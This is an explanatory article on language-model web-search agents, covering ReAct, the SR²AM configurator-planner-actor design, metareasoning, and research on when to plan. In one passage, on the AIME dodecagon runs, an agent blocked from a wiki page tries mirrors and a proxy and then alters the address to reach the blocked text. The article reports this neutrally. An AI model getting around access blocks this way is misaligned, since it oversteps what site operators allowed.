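# Planning, reflection and tool calls in language-model web-search agents: how a configurator decides when to plan, critique and act

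## How a language model searches the web in a loop

A web-search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web, reading pages and running code. On its own, a language model can only write text, one word piece (a *token*) at a time, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. It may invent a fact if asked for one it lacks. Developers get around these limits by wrapping the model in a small program, the *harness*, which scans the model's output for requests to use outside tools, runs those tools, and adds the results to the text the model reads next.

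At each step, a web-search agent can write a plan, criticise its existing plan, or simply make the next search. Most agents have no separate part that makes this choice. Some recent ones use a *configurator* to make it, because planning at every step takes extra computation. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, SR²AM (short for Self-Regulated Simulative Reasoning Agentic LLM). In the simpler design, the *plain loop*, the model reasons as it likes before each request, and nothing regulates that reasoning.

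### The plain loop

The model starts with a question and writes out, in ordinary prose, what it knows and what it should look for. It then writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs in a format the harness can parse. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the record, which also holds the question and the model's earlier reasoning and calls. This completes one *turn*. The model then reads the whole record again and starts the next turn. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a tool call. A run can also end without an answer because it reaches a limit on turns, the record becomes too long for the model to read, or a tool call fails. The full record of one attempt is called its *trajectory*.

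In symbols, close to those that Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, use, the history before turn $t$ is

$$h_t = (q, z_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $a$ the action and $o$ the result (the "observation"). The model, with parameters $\theta$, produces the next reasoning and action from that history: $(z_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$. Everything the agent does next depends on $h_t$ and on nothing else, which is the source of most of the trouble below.

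Deng and colleagues print a full run that shows the loop. The agent had to name the co-founder and chief executive of a US company founded in 2016. The chief executive had once worked for the CIA, and the other co-founder, the chief technology officer, had discovered a software vulnerability named Ring-Road. The agent, the smaller version of SR²AM, drafted and revised a plan, then began searching with two queries about companies founded in 2016 with a CIA connection. The results were mostly about Palantir, which was founded in 2003. On the second turn it searched for the discoverer of Ring-Road instead, and one result mentioned a startup whose chief executive was Jacob W. Crisp. On the third it opened a Purdue University news release about the startup, Spotlight Cybersecurity. Over the next four turns it checked the founding year, Crisp's time at the CIA (one search and one page visit) and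 the other founder's title. On the eighth turn it gave Crisp as its answer.

### ReAct and its descendants

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its name, from "reasoning" and "acting". Some earlier language models reasoned step by step in writing without looking anything up, and others issued search commands without written reasoning. ReAct combines the two by expanding the agent's set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all pieces of language. A piece of language, called a "thought", has no effect on the outside world and returns no result. It only adds to the context from which the model chooses its next action.

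The first version of ReAct used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with a handful of worked examples in its prompt and no further training. The model could fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given string, or submit an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without tools. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it got 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone.

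The better argument for the loop came from reading the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the sampled failures of the model that reasoned without tools, and for none of ReAct's. ReAct had two weaknesses of its own, both of which persist today. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of its failures, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

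In their 2022 work, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action on question-answering tasks. On longer tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a text-based household game, they let the model decide when to write one, an early form of the choice a configurator makes.

Search agents in 2026 are still based on ReAct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the pattern "that all modern loops inherit". Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) define their agent in ReAct's terms in *LiteResearcher*, and the agent in *ModalSearcher* (2026) extends ReAct to searching for images. Liu and Zhu ran six current agents through one ReAct harness to compare them.

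In an alternative called Search as Code, the model writes a short program that runs many searches, merges and filters the results, and returns only selected passages. *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this with the built-in web search of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find, Search as Code raised accuracy from 82.25% to 85.21% and cut time per question by 30.3%. On a second benchmark, which asks for tables of collected facts, the time saving was similar, but quality fell slightly. The model still works in a loop, reading what its program returned and deciding what to do next, but it does more in each turn.

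### Three tools and their limits

SR²AM has the usual three tools. The first is a search engine that accepts several queries per call and optional settings such as date and location. In the Ring-Road run, the agent sent two or three differently worded queries in every search, so that one bad phrasing did not waste a whole turn.

The second tool reads web pages. The agent supplies an address and a goal, such as finding out who founded a company. The tool fetches the page and keeps the first 28,000 tokens, which a second language model summarises for that goal. Only the summary goes back to the agent. This saves a lot of room in the agent's context, but the agent never sees anything beyond the cut, and the summary can omit details that the goal did not mention. Deng and colleagues found that the choice of summarising model made little difference.

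The third is a Python runner for arithmetic and data processing. It is *stateless*, meaning it keeps no memory between calls, so each script must load its own libraries and define its own data. The agent gets back only what the script prints, or an error message. Language models often write code as though variables from earlier calls still existed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a runner with memory might be more stable, but report that their models learned through training to work without it.

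Each SR²AM run is limited by its number of turns and by the model's *context length*, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), can take up to 50 turns and read up to 40,960 tokens at once. The larger one, with 30 billion, can take up to 100 turns and read up to 131,072 tokens. Context length is the tighter limit for both models because SR²AM keeps its entire history. Spread evenly over all turns, it leaves the smaller model about 820 tokens per turn for reasoning, tool call and result together, and the larger model about 1,300. A single unsummarised page of 28,000 tokens would fill more than two thirds of the smaller model's context.

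### Why the loop is hard to run well

When the record outgrows the context length, the run stops, usually with no answer. This is called *context overflow*, and search results are its main cause. Liu and Zhu tested their six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which human annotators had marked the relevant ones. Snippets from search results filled 66% to 85% of the context, while pages that the agents chose to open filled only 2% to 16%. Each search returned five snippets of up to 512 tokens, so thirty searches could add almost 77,000 tokens. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, typically made about thirty searches, and 38% of its runs ended without an answer, overwhelmingly because of overflow. Reasoning also uses up context. By the end of one training experiment by Deng and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model with no separate planning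 parts overflowed in 22.4% of its runs.

Mistakes also stay in the record. If the agent wrongly concludes on turn three that a company is French, that conclusion is part of $h_t$ on every later turn and affects both the agent's queries and how it interprets the results. *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) calls this an error cascade and notes that compressing the record to avoid overflow can make a cascade harder to repair.

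Many failed runs evidently go wrong late, when the agent is weighing candidates or writing its answer. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs, averaging 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, and had annotators mark the earliest decision that established each failure. In 45.9% of cases, that decision fell in the final third of the run. The true share may differ because the sample leaves out failures that the annotators could not trace from the record alone.

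Finally, each query depends on what the last one returned. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, isolated this effect using small invented worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so that models could not answer from memory. They kept the first page of search results the same except for the order of two documents, one supporting the right answer and one a wrong answer. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth was unclear because some responses were missing. When the same models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of them. This condition was also easier because the models did not have to find or open anything, so searching may not account for the whole difference.

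In another test, Xiao and Yu filled the agent's record with either ten steps of work on a dead end or ten neutral steps of the same length, then checked whether the agent moved to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched 63.5 points less often after the dead end than after the neutral steps. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often, and one showed no drop. Agents can also get stuck on their own wording. In the experiments of *Harness-Search* (2026), several agents returned in later turns to terms resembling their first query.

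More turns do not fix these problems. In Liu and Zhu's comparison, the most accurate agent (74.1%) made a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate (38.0%) made 33. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones. Liu and Zhu attribute the extra length mostly to agents continuing to search because they have not found the evidence, which seems right. This means that a higher turn limit mainly produces more of the same queries, and that improvements come from what the agent decides between calls.

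### Two kinds of training

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing language model further on example trajectories, often from a stronger *teacher model*, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. The method suits the mechanics of the loop. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, credit it with teaching call formats and basic patterns of steps. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared, but after fine-tuning on just 3,000 successful trajectories it was the best. The weakness of supervised fine-tuning is that the model trains only on recorded steps, so it never practises continuing after its own mistakes.

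In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries a question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. This requires only a question with a known answer and a reliable grader, not an example trajectory. The model learns nothing from questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong, because its attempts all score the same, so Qu and colleagues keep only those that it answers correctly in one to seven of eight tries. The model encounters blocked pages and useless results during its own attempts, so it can learn to recover from them and to judge when to stop. Li and colleagues regard this as the main reason to prefer reinforcement learning for long research tasks. SR²AM, LiteResearcher and ModalSearcher all use supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

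### One geometry problem, three runs

Deng and colleagues print three attempts at a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It asks how many rectangles fit inside a regular dodecagon (a twelve-sided polygon) if every side of the rectangle must lie on a side or a diagonal of the dodecagon. The answer is 315. The attempts come from the fully trained 30-billion-parameter SR²AM, the same model before reinforcement learning, and a model given supervised fine-tuning on ordinary reasoning without written plans. All three searched for a published solution, which makes test scores harder to interpret. They each found a homework site giving 66 and correctly rejected it, and were blocked from their preferred source, a page on the Art of Problem Solving wiki.

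The fully trained model finished in 11 messages (about two per turn, one from the model and one from the tool). Its first plan included counting the rectangles by computer if it found no solution. After the block, it planned to try other solution sites, and one of them gave 315 by two separate methods.

Before reinforcement learning, the model needed 61 messages. Its plans named only the next step. After the block, it spent more than 25 rounds trying to reach the same page through text-only mirrors and a proxy service, and it guessed 108 and then 153 without justification. It finally got the raw wiki text by altering the page's address, and answered correctly.

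The model with ordinary reasoning failed after 57 messages. It started from the wrong assumption that a rectangle's corners must be corners of the dodecagon. Any such rectangle has two diameters as its diagonals, and the dodecagon has six diameters, which gives $\binom{6}{2} = 15$. A Python script also returned 15 because it counted only these rectangles. The model's reasoning later included corners where diagonals cross, but it never found the full count, and it used over 30 messages on other websites. Its last tool call contained a web address with thousands of repeated zeros, which the harness could not process, and the run ended without an answer.

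The string of zeros was the model's error, but some malformed calls result from a mismatch between the model and its harness. In Liu and Zhu's study, 11.3% of Tongyi DeepResearch's search calls were invalid because the model sent its queries as a list and the harness accepted only a single string.

Deng and colleagues attribute the short run to plans that anticipate problems. This is plausible, but the run only partly supports it, since the model never used its computational fallback and was helped instead by a plan that pointed it to other sites. The 61-message run also had plans, so having a plan is not enough. The comparison also covers only one problem, which the researchers selected, with three attempts per model. The fully trained model answered correctly three times, the model before reinforcement learning twice, and the model with ordinary reasoning once.

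## The four parts: configurator, planner, reflection and actor

In the plain loop, the model reasons freely in a single stretch between tool calls. SR²AM divides that reasoning among four parts. A configurator chooses among the other three: a planner, which writes a plan of one or more future steps; a reflection step, which criticises a plan or a result and suggests changes; and an actor, which issues the next tool call or the final answer. Planners and actors are common in older agents. The configurator is unusual, though the problem it addresses is older than language models.

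### Reasoning about when to compute

A program that plays a board game against the clock has to limit how long it thinks about each move, because every position it examines uses time it could spend on a later one. Russell and Wefald (1989) used such games to study how a machine could decide which computations are worth doing. Their paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, describes an Othello program that chose its search steps by their estimated usefulness. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only lines of play that cannot affect the result, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions with the same function, so the advantage came from choosing what to examine.

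Their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, applies the idea to agents in general. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses works in cognitive science, the first chapter treats a computation as an action with an expected value of its own. That value depends on the time that passes and on whether the computation leads the agent to a better outside action than the one it already favoured. In symbols, for a computation $C$,

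$$V(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[U(a_C) - U(a_0)\right] - T(C),$$

where $a_0$ is the action the agent would take without computing, $a_C$ is the action it prefers afterwards, $U$ is how good an action is, and $T(C)$ is the cost of the time. Russell and Wefald call the problem of deciding whether to deliberate *metareasoning*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the third chapter, gives two cases in which computing is a mistake: the time costs more than the gain, or the result cannot change what the agent does. The Ring-Road run has an example of the latter. By the fourth turn the agent had a candidate company and needed its founding year. Any sensible plan would have started with a search for that year, so writing one would have used tokens and changed nothing.

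The theory fits web search imperfectly because it assumes that the agent knows the outcome of each external action and is unsure only how good that outcome is. An agent searches because it does not know what it will find. Russell and Wefald also showed in 1989 that a common-sense shortcut, valuing each computation as though the agent would act immediately after it, is not valid in general. For example, a first draft of a plan may be worth little until a critique has corrected it.

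### LeCun's configurator

Yann LeCun uses the term "configurator" in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and a cost module measures the agent's "discomfort" in each state as a single number. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

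The agent can act in two ways. In Mode-1, it goes directly from the estimated state to an action. In Mode-2, it plans:

1. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the state after each one.
3. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
4. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating the earlier steps as needed.
5. The agent carries out only the first action or first few, looks at the world again, and starts over.

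LeCun considers Mode-2 demanding because the agent has only one world model, which can serve one task at a time. The agent can train its Mode-1 policy to imitate the actions Mode-2 found, so that it can later perform the skill without planning.

Having a single world model is also the reason for the configurator. LeCun expects most knowledge about an environment to be useful for many tasks, with only a small part of the model needing adjustment for each. The configurator makes that adjustment by changing parameters, routing signals, or, where a module is a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), giving it extra input tokens. It also sets subgoals. The cost module computes

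$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are built-in costs that training cannot change, such as a robot's equivalent of pain, and the $TC_j$ are learned costs. By changing the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, the configurator points the agent at a different subgoal. LeCun advises keeping the changes to the built-in part simple, because elaborate ones could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any safety guardrails among them.

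LeCun left open how a configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. A few months earlier, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had listed how to build and train the configurator among the design's open questions.

SR²AM's configurator has a much narrower job than LeCun's. It chooses an operation, such as writing a new plan or continuing with the old one, and does not change the model's parameters. The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describe LeCun's configurator as a means of switching between tasks, while SR²AM's can run several times within one turn of one task. LeCun's section on designing the configurator gives no rule for choosing between Mode-1 and Mode-2, which is close to the choice SR²AM's configurator is meant to make. LeCun's actor both proposes sequences of actions and carries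 them out, while SR²AM uses a separate planner to propose them.

SR²AM's configurator works more like Russell and Wefald's metareasoning than like LeCun's configurator. However, it does not explicitly calculate value, because the model learns its decisions from examples and rewards. The connection is only a resemblance, and Deng and colleagues cite neither work, instead crediting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. One of LeCun's mechanisms does have a counterpart in SR²AM, where the configurator's output becomes extra input tokens when the same model writes the plan.

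### The three-factor formula

Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the agent's *belief state* at turn $t$, its current understanding of the task as inferred from the record so far. In the formula of Deng and colleagues, up to notation, the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ is

$$P(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t) = \sum_{c_t,\, u_t} \underbrace{\kappa(u_t \mid \hat{s}_t)}_{\text{configurator}}\; \underbrace{\pi_f(c_t \mid \hat{s}_t, u_t)}_{\text{planner}}\; \underbrace{\alpha(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t, c_t)}_{\text{actor}}.$$

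The agent works through the factors from left to right. The configurator $\kappa$ assigns a probability to each decision $u_t$, such as making a new plan, continuing the current one or skipping planning. Given that decision, the planner $\pi_f$ assigns a probability to each plan $c_t$. The subscript $f$ stands for a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from an action; in SR²AM this is the language model itself. Given the belief state and the plan, the actor $\alpha$ assigns a probability to each action. The product of the three is the probability of reaching an action through one particular decision and plan, and summing over all decisions and plans gives the action's total probability.

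Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that after the second turn of the Ring-Road run, the configurator continues the existing plan with probability 0.8 and asks for a new one with probability 0.2. Under the existing plan, the actor opens the Purdue news release with probability 0.9. If the planner writes a new plan, half of the plans it might write point to the release, and the actor then opens it with probability 0.9. The other half point elsewhere, and the actor opens it anyway with probability 0.1. The total is

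$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.82.$$

The agent never works out this sum. It draws one decision, then one plan, then one action.

Deng and colleagues give the plain loop the same form, with a single variable $z_t$ in place of the decision and the plan, and one factor, $\rho$, for how likely the agent is to write it:

$$P(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t) = \sum_{z_t} \rho(z_t \mid \hat{s}_t)\; \alpha(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t, z_t).$$

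Here $z_t$ can be any reasoning at all, so it may or may not contain a plan. The three-factor version requires a decision and, when that decision calls for one, a plan. This is a weak requirement mathematically, because the rules of probability let us split the behaviour of any agent that writes decisions and plans into three such factors, provided the actor's factor may also depend on $u_t$. The formula's only real assumption is that the configurator's decision affects the action only through the plan. Experiments are needed to tell whether agents do better when they produce these pieces separately.

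The labels come from Kahneman, who called fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Deng and colleagues call the actor System I and the planner System II, and add System III for the configurator, which regulates the other two. Their formula covers one decision per turn, but they let it repeat as a series of decisions $u_{t1}, u_{t2}, \dots$, with a possible new plan at each round. Reflection has no system number and no factor of its own in the formula. They group it with the modules that help form the belief state, so a critique is an input to the configurator's next decision.

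### The Ring-Road run, part by part

SR²AM-v0.1-8B, the smaller model, marks off each part's text with tags, so its printed runs show which part wrote what. The Ring-Road question comes from BrowseComp. The agent wrote eight passages before the first search results arrived:

| Part | What it wrote in turn 1 |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Restated the question, sketched five steps and called for a plan |
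| Planner | Seven steps, starting with US companies founded in 2016 with a CIA connection; Ring-Road came third, as a check on each candidate |
| Configurator | Found no gaps in the plan and proposed to start searching |
| Reflection step | Called the plan solid, then suggested five refinements, including an immediate search for the person who found Ring-Road |
| Configurator | Decided to add that search to the plan |
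| Planner | Eight steps, with the Ring-Road search first |
| Configurator | Chose queries about 2016 companies and the CIA |
| Actor | Sent two such queries |

Two of these passages do not follow from the ones before them. After the first plan, the configurator proposed a search, but a critique came next, probably because the prompt used to generate the model's training examples instructed the teacher model to reflect after planning. Then, although the revised plan put Ring-Road first, the configurator chose the first step of the old plan.

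The revision took effect one turn late. On turn 2, with only the Palantir results available, the configurator noted that the plan also called for a direct search on Ring-Road, and the actor sent three queries for it. From turn 3 to turn 7, the configurator picked the next page to open or fact to confirm, and the actor made the tool call. Some of this checking was unnecessary. On turn 6 the configurator asked for the article behind a search snippet about the chief executive's time at the CIA, and on turn 7 it asked for confirmation of the other founder's title, even though it noted that the Purdue release already gave the title. On turn 8 the configurator checked off the conditions in the question and the actor gave the answer.

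Over the whole run, the configurator wrote eleven passages, the actor eight, the planner two and the reflection step one. After turn 1, the configurator also did the checking that a reflection step might have done.

The critique probably saved some turns. The first plan would have reached Ring-Road only through a list of candidate companies, and the first search found no suitable candidate. The direct query found the company at once. But an agent without a reflection step might have thought of the same query after seeing the Palantir results, and Deng and colleagues don't report such a run for comparison.

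The run also shows that the boundaries between the parts are loose. In the last configurator passage of turn 1, the model wrote out two queries, which the actor sent almost unchanged. The configurator had in effect chosen the action, whereas in the formula it influences the action only through the plan. The boundary is even harder to find in the larger model, SR²AM-v1.0-30B, which has no configurator tags and reasons freely before writing either a plan or "None". Deng and colleagues count that free reasoning as System I when they describe the training data, but identify it as the configurator, System III, when they annotate a sample run. The labels seem best read as names for roles that a passage can play, sometimes two at once. This matters for any experiment that removes one "system" to measure its contribution.

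### A workflow fixed by developers

SR²AM puts all four parts inside one model's reasoning, but developers can build a similar structure without training anything. *OpenSearch's Plan-execute-reflect agents* describes one such design in the open-source search software OpenSearch. One language model writes a plan as a list of steps. An executor, which may be the same model or a different one, carries out the first step with the available tools and returns its result. The planner reads the result and returns the remaining steps, changed if necessary. This repeats until the planner gives a final answer.

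A developer can set this up in an afternoon with a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and can change the behaviour by editing the prompts. The planner and the executor can be different models, so an expensive one can plan while a cheaper one carries out the steps. Recent versions also report how many tokens each call uses, so developers can easily see which calls cost the most.

This simple design does not let OpenSearch's agent skip a re-evaluation. If it handled the Ring-Road question in seven steps of one tool call each, the planner would write one plan and then review it seven times, listing the remaining steps on each review that did not end the task. For the same question, SR²AM wrote two plans and one critique. Its configurator also wrote a short passage after every result, which amounts to a light review, so it saved work mainly by not rewriting the plan. OpenSearch's agent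 can add, drop or change steps, but it cannot decide that a step is too routine to need review, or that a plan needs criticism before the first step. It also does not improve with use unless a developer changes the prompts or the model.

*Workflow distillation* removes some of these limits by training a single model to imitate a fixed workflow. In Chain-of-Agents, one such method, the model chooses among planning, reflection and tool use at each turn without an outside program directing it. It still inherits ordering rules from the workflow, such as having to plan before acting, and Deng and colleagues criticise it for leaving little room for free reasoning. SR²AM's smaller model has a milder version of the same problem if its first critique was a habit learned from the teacher's prompt, which seems likely.

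### Separate models for searching and answering

*AI-SearchPlanner* (Mei, Yang and Chen, 2025) splits the work between two models and trains only one. The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, reasons at each turn and then either sends search queries or passes everything it has gathered to a second model, which writes the answer. During training the second model was a frozen Qwen3-32B. The trained model, called the "search planner", covers three of SR²AM's roles, since it decides whether to go on, what to look for and which queries to send. There is no separate critique during a run.

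Mei and colleagues trained the small model by reinforcement learning with a reward that compares planning with doing without it. Let $S(\cdot)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $a$ be the answer after planned searching, and let $a_I$ and $a_R$ be the answers that come from no search and from a single simple search. The main part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + S(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\max\{S(a_I), S(a_R)\}.$$

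The planner earns 1.5 if it succeeds where both simple methods fail, 1 if it succeeds and so does at least one of them, 0.5 if everything fails, and 0 if it fails on a question that a simple method got right. The frozen model can add up to 0.5 for a sensible search process. A further term prices effort. With $L$ turns and $Q$ queries, it is

$$\alpha\left[\max\left(0,\, 1 - \tfrac{L}{5}\right) + \max\left(0,\, 1 - \tfrac{Q}{10}\right)\right],$$

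so a run with two turns and four queries earns $1.2\alpha$, and one with five turns and ten queries earns nothing. By raising $\alpha$, a developer can buy speed at some risk to accuracy.

Averaged over seven sets of questions answerable from Wikipedia, the pair of models got 59.7% right, compared with 53.9% for Qwen3-32B with a single simple search. That planner was trained with $\alpha = 0$, so it faced no penalty for searching. The gains came mostly from questions that need several facts. The score rose from 39.7% to 56.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but fell from 82.4% to 80.0% on TriviaQA, where most questions need one fact. On Bamboogle, the pair scored 56.8%, below the 64.8% that Qwen3-32B scored without searching.

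The strongest argument for the split is that the planner also worked with answering models it had not trained with. DeepSeek-R1 went from 62.0% with a simple search to 64.8% with the planner, and DeepSeek-V3 from 53.5% to 61.0%. With an untrained Qwen2.5-7B writing the answers, the pair scored 55.4%. Search-R1, an earlier agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that learned to search and answer as one model, scored 51.9%. Both systems use 7-billion-parameter models, so this last comparison isolates the benefit of the split fairly well, although the planner also had a different reward and learned with the help of the much larger Qwen3-32B. All these tests used a fixed copy of Wikipedia and at most five turns, so they are weak evidence about performance on questions as long as BrowseComp's.

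This arrangement suits a company that already runs a large model and cannot or does not want to retrain it. A small model does the repeated work, and the large one reads the gathered material once, at the end. If the large model finds that a fact is missing, it cannot trigger another search. Training can correct the planner's mistakes but not the large model's, and a planner that gathered the right pages still loses reward if the large model answers incorrectly. Every training attempt also needs calls to the large model to answer the question and grade the search.

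### Stages within one model

SR²AM uses one language model for all its reasoning, and each part can read everything the others have written. The actor can use the planner's reasons for ordering the steps, and the configurator can detect when a result contradicts the plan. Reinforcement learning can improve all four parts together, because the reward for the final answer applies to the tokens of every part. The agent can also write a plan, criticise it and replace it in one turn, then go seven turns without writing another plan, as it did in the Ring-Road run.

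This flexibility requires a trained model. The smaller SR²AM learned from 4,845 example trajectories, and its training took three hours on 8 graphics processors and then about 3.3 days on 32. The second stage took about six days on 32 processors for the larger model. A developer cannot simply swap in a better planner, and the same large model has to write even the most routine decisions. All the parts also share one context, so a long critique on turn 1 takes up room that search results may need on turn 20.

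It is also hard to tell which part caused a failure, because the reward penalizes a bad plan, a needless critique and a careless query equally when the answer is wrong. With OpenSearch's agent, developers can read the planner's output after each step and change the planner's prompt. With AI-SearchPlanner, they can try a different answering model and see whether the score changes. Deng and colleagues tested SR²AM mainly on overall accuracy and token use. They leave it to future work to compare the configurator's decisions with the best choices in hindsight, and the planner's predictions with what happened.

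## Deciding when to plan

In the Ring-Road run, SR²AM wrote two plans on its first turn and none on the next seven. A configurator repeatedly chooses whether to keep the current plan or use tokens on a new one. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a comparison between the benefits and drawbacks of a new plan, and measures how often planning is worthwhile in two text-based games.

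### What a new plan is worth

Their agent holds one plan at a time. At step $t$ it reads its context $c_t$, which contains the latest observation and the recent history, and either keeps the old plan $p_{t-1}$ or writes a new one, $p_t$. The *planning advantage* is the expected gain from writing a new one:

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t \sim \psi}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right].$$

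Here $V(c, p)$ is the future reward the agent can expect if it follows plan $p$ from now on. The planner $\psi$ might write any of several plans, so the formula averages over them. The agent should plan only when this gain is larger than the cost:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The token cost grows with the length of the plan, and the latency cost is the time the agent spends writing it. The noise cost is the harm from changing course too often. Paglieri and colleagues model the noise cost as $k f_p (1 - \bar{Q}_p)$, where $k$ is a constant, $f_p$ is how often the agent plans and $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans. Frequent planning therefore adds no noise cost if every plan is perfect, but a lot if most are poor.

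Suppose, for example, that a search agent has a 0.50 chance of answering correctly under its current plan, and that writing a new plan carries a penalty of 0.04 on the same scale. A new plan is worth writing if it raises the chance to 0.58, a gain of 0.08, but not if it raises it to 0.52, a gain of 0.02. The agent cannot know beforehand which of the two it will get. If the better plan has probability $q$, the expected gain is $0.02 + 0.06q$, so planning is worthwhile when $q$ is above one third.

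An agent can't apply the rule exactly. To compute the gain, it would have to write the new plan and evaluate it, which would use most of the tokens the rule is meant to weigh. A configurator can therefore only predict the gain. Someone also has to decide how many tokens a correct answer is worth, which depends on the answer's value to the user. The noise term may count some harm twice, since a plan that makes the agent hesitate should already have a lower $V$. Paglieri and colleagues avoid these problems by training the agent on the game's reward, without having it calculate either side of the rule. They rely on training to produce roughly the right decisions.

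Russell and Wefald define the value of a computation in the same way, except that they compare against the action the agent would take without computing, while Paglieri and colleagues compare against the old plan. An old plan can lose value, which Paglieri and colleagues call *plan drift*. A broad plan lasts longer than a detailed one but gives less guidance. Mistakes in the planner's knowledge and surprises in the environment speed up the drift. Web pages rarely change during a run, so a search agent's plan mostly goes out of date because the agent has learned something, such as that its first line of search is unproductive.

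### Planning every few steps

The two test environments are not much like the web. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as gathering resources and making tools. In partially observable graph search, the agent moves through a network of nodes towards a target and sees only the connections near its position. Both environments pause while the agent thinks, so there is no penalty for latency. A new plan replaces the old one in the agent's context, whereas SR²AM keeps every plan it writes.

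Paglieri and colleagues first tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, without further training. They told it never to plan, to plan once every few steps, or to plan at every step, and ran each version 100 times. In Crafter, its score rose from 0.343 without plans to 0.379 with a plan every four steps, then fell to 0.349 with a plan at every step. Planning at every step scored 0.006 higher than never planning but used 69 times as many tokens.

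Results from graph search suggest why. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the node it had left two steps earlier. The agent that always planned did this most, and the one that never planned also did it often. Agents that planned at intermediate intervals backtracked less and reached the target more often. The researchers conclude that constant replanning makes an agent keep changing course, and that longer contexts may also distract the model from the information it needs.

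They call the best interval a "Goldilocks" zone and describe the pattern as consistent across models and environments, but the results of their additional tests are less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the 70B model, got sharply worse the more it planned in Crafter and in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse at graph search as it planned more, and did better with no plan or a single plan at the start. In Crafter, Gemini did much worse when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its built-in reasoning. The best planning frequency appears to depend on the model and the task, and may be zero for a strong model on an easy task.

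Prompts such as "plan only when necessary" did not work reliably as an alternative to planning at a fixed interval. When left to decide for themselves, the models tended to plan either always or never.

### Training a model to choose

Since prompting failed, Paglieri and colleagues trained the 8B model in two stages. First, the 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter as a teacher. In each game it planned at a fixed interval, drawn at random from 2 to 12 steps, using 16 different planning prompts. The 8B model learned to imitate these games under a single prompt that let it decide when to plan. Another copy learned from the same games with the plans deleted. Because the intervals were random, the 8B model could learn from the examples how to mix planning with acting, but not when a plan was needed. It had to learn that in the second stage, through reinforcement learning on the game's reward.

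| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation only | Model chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
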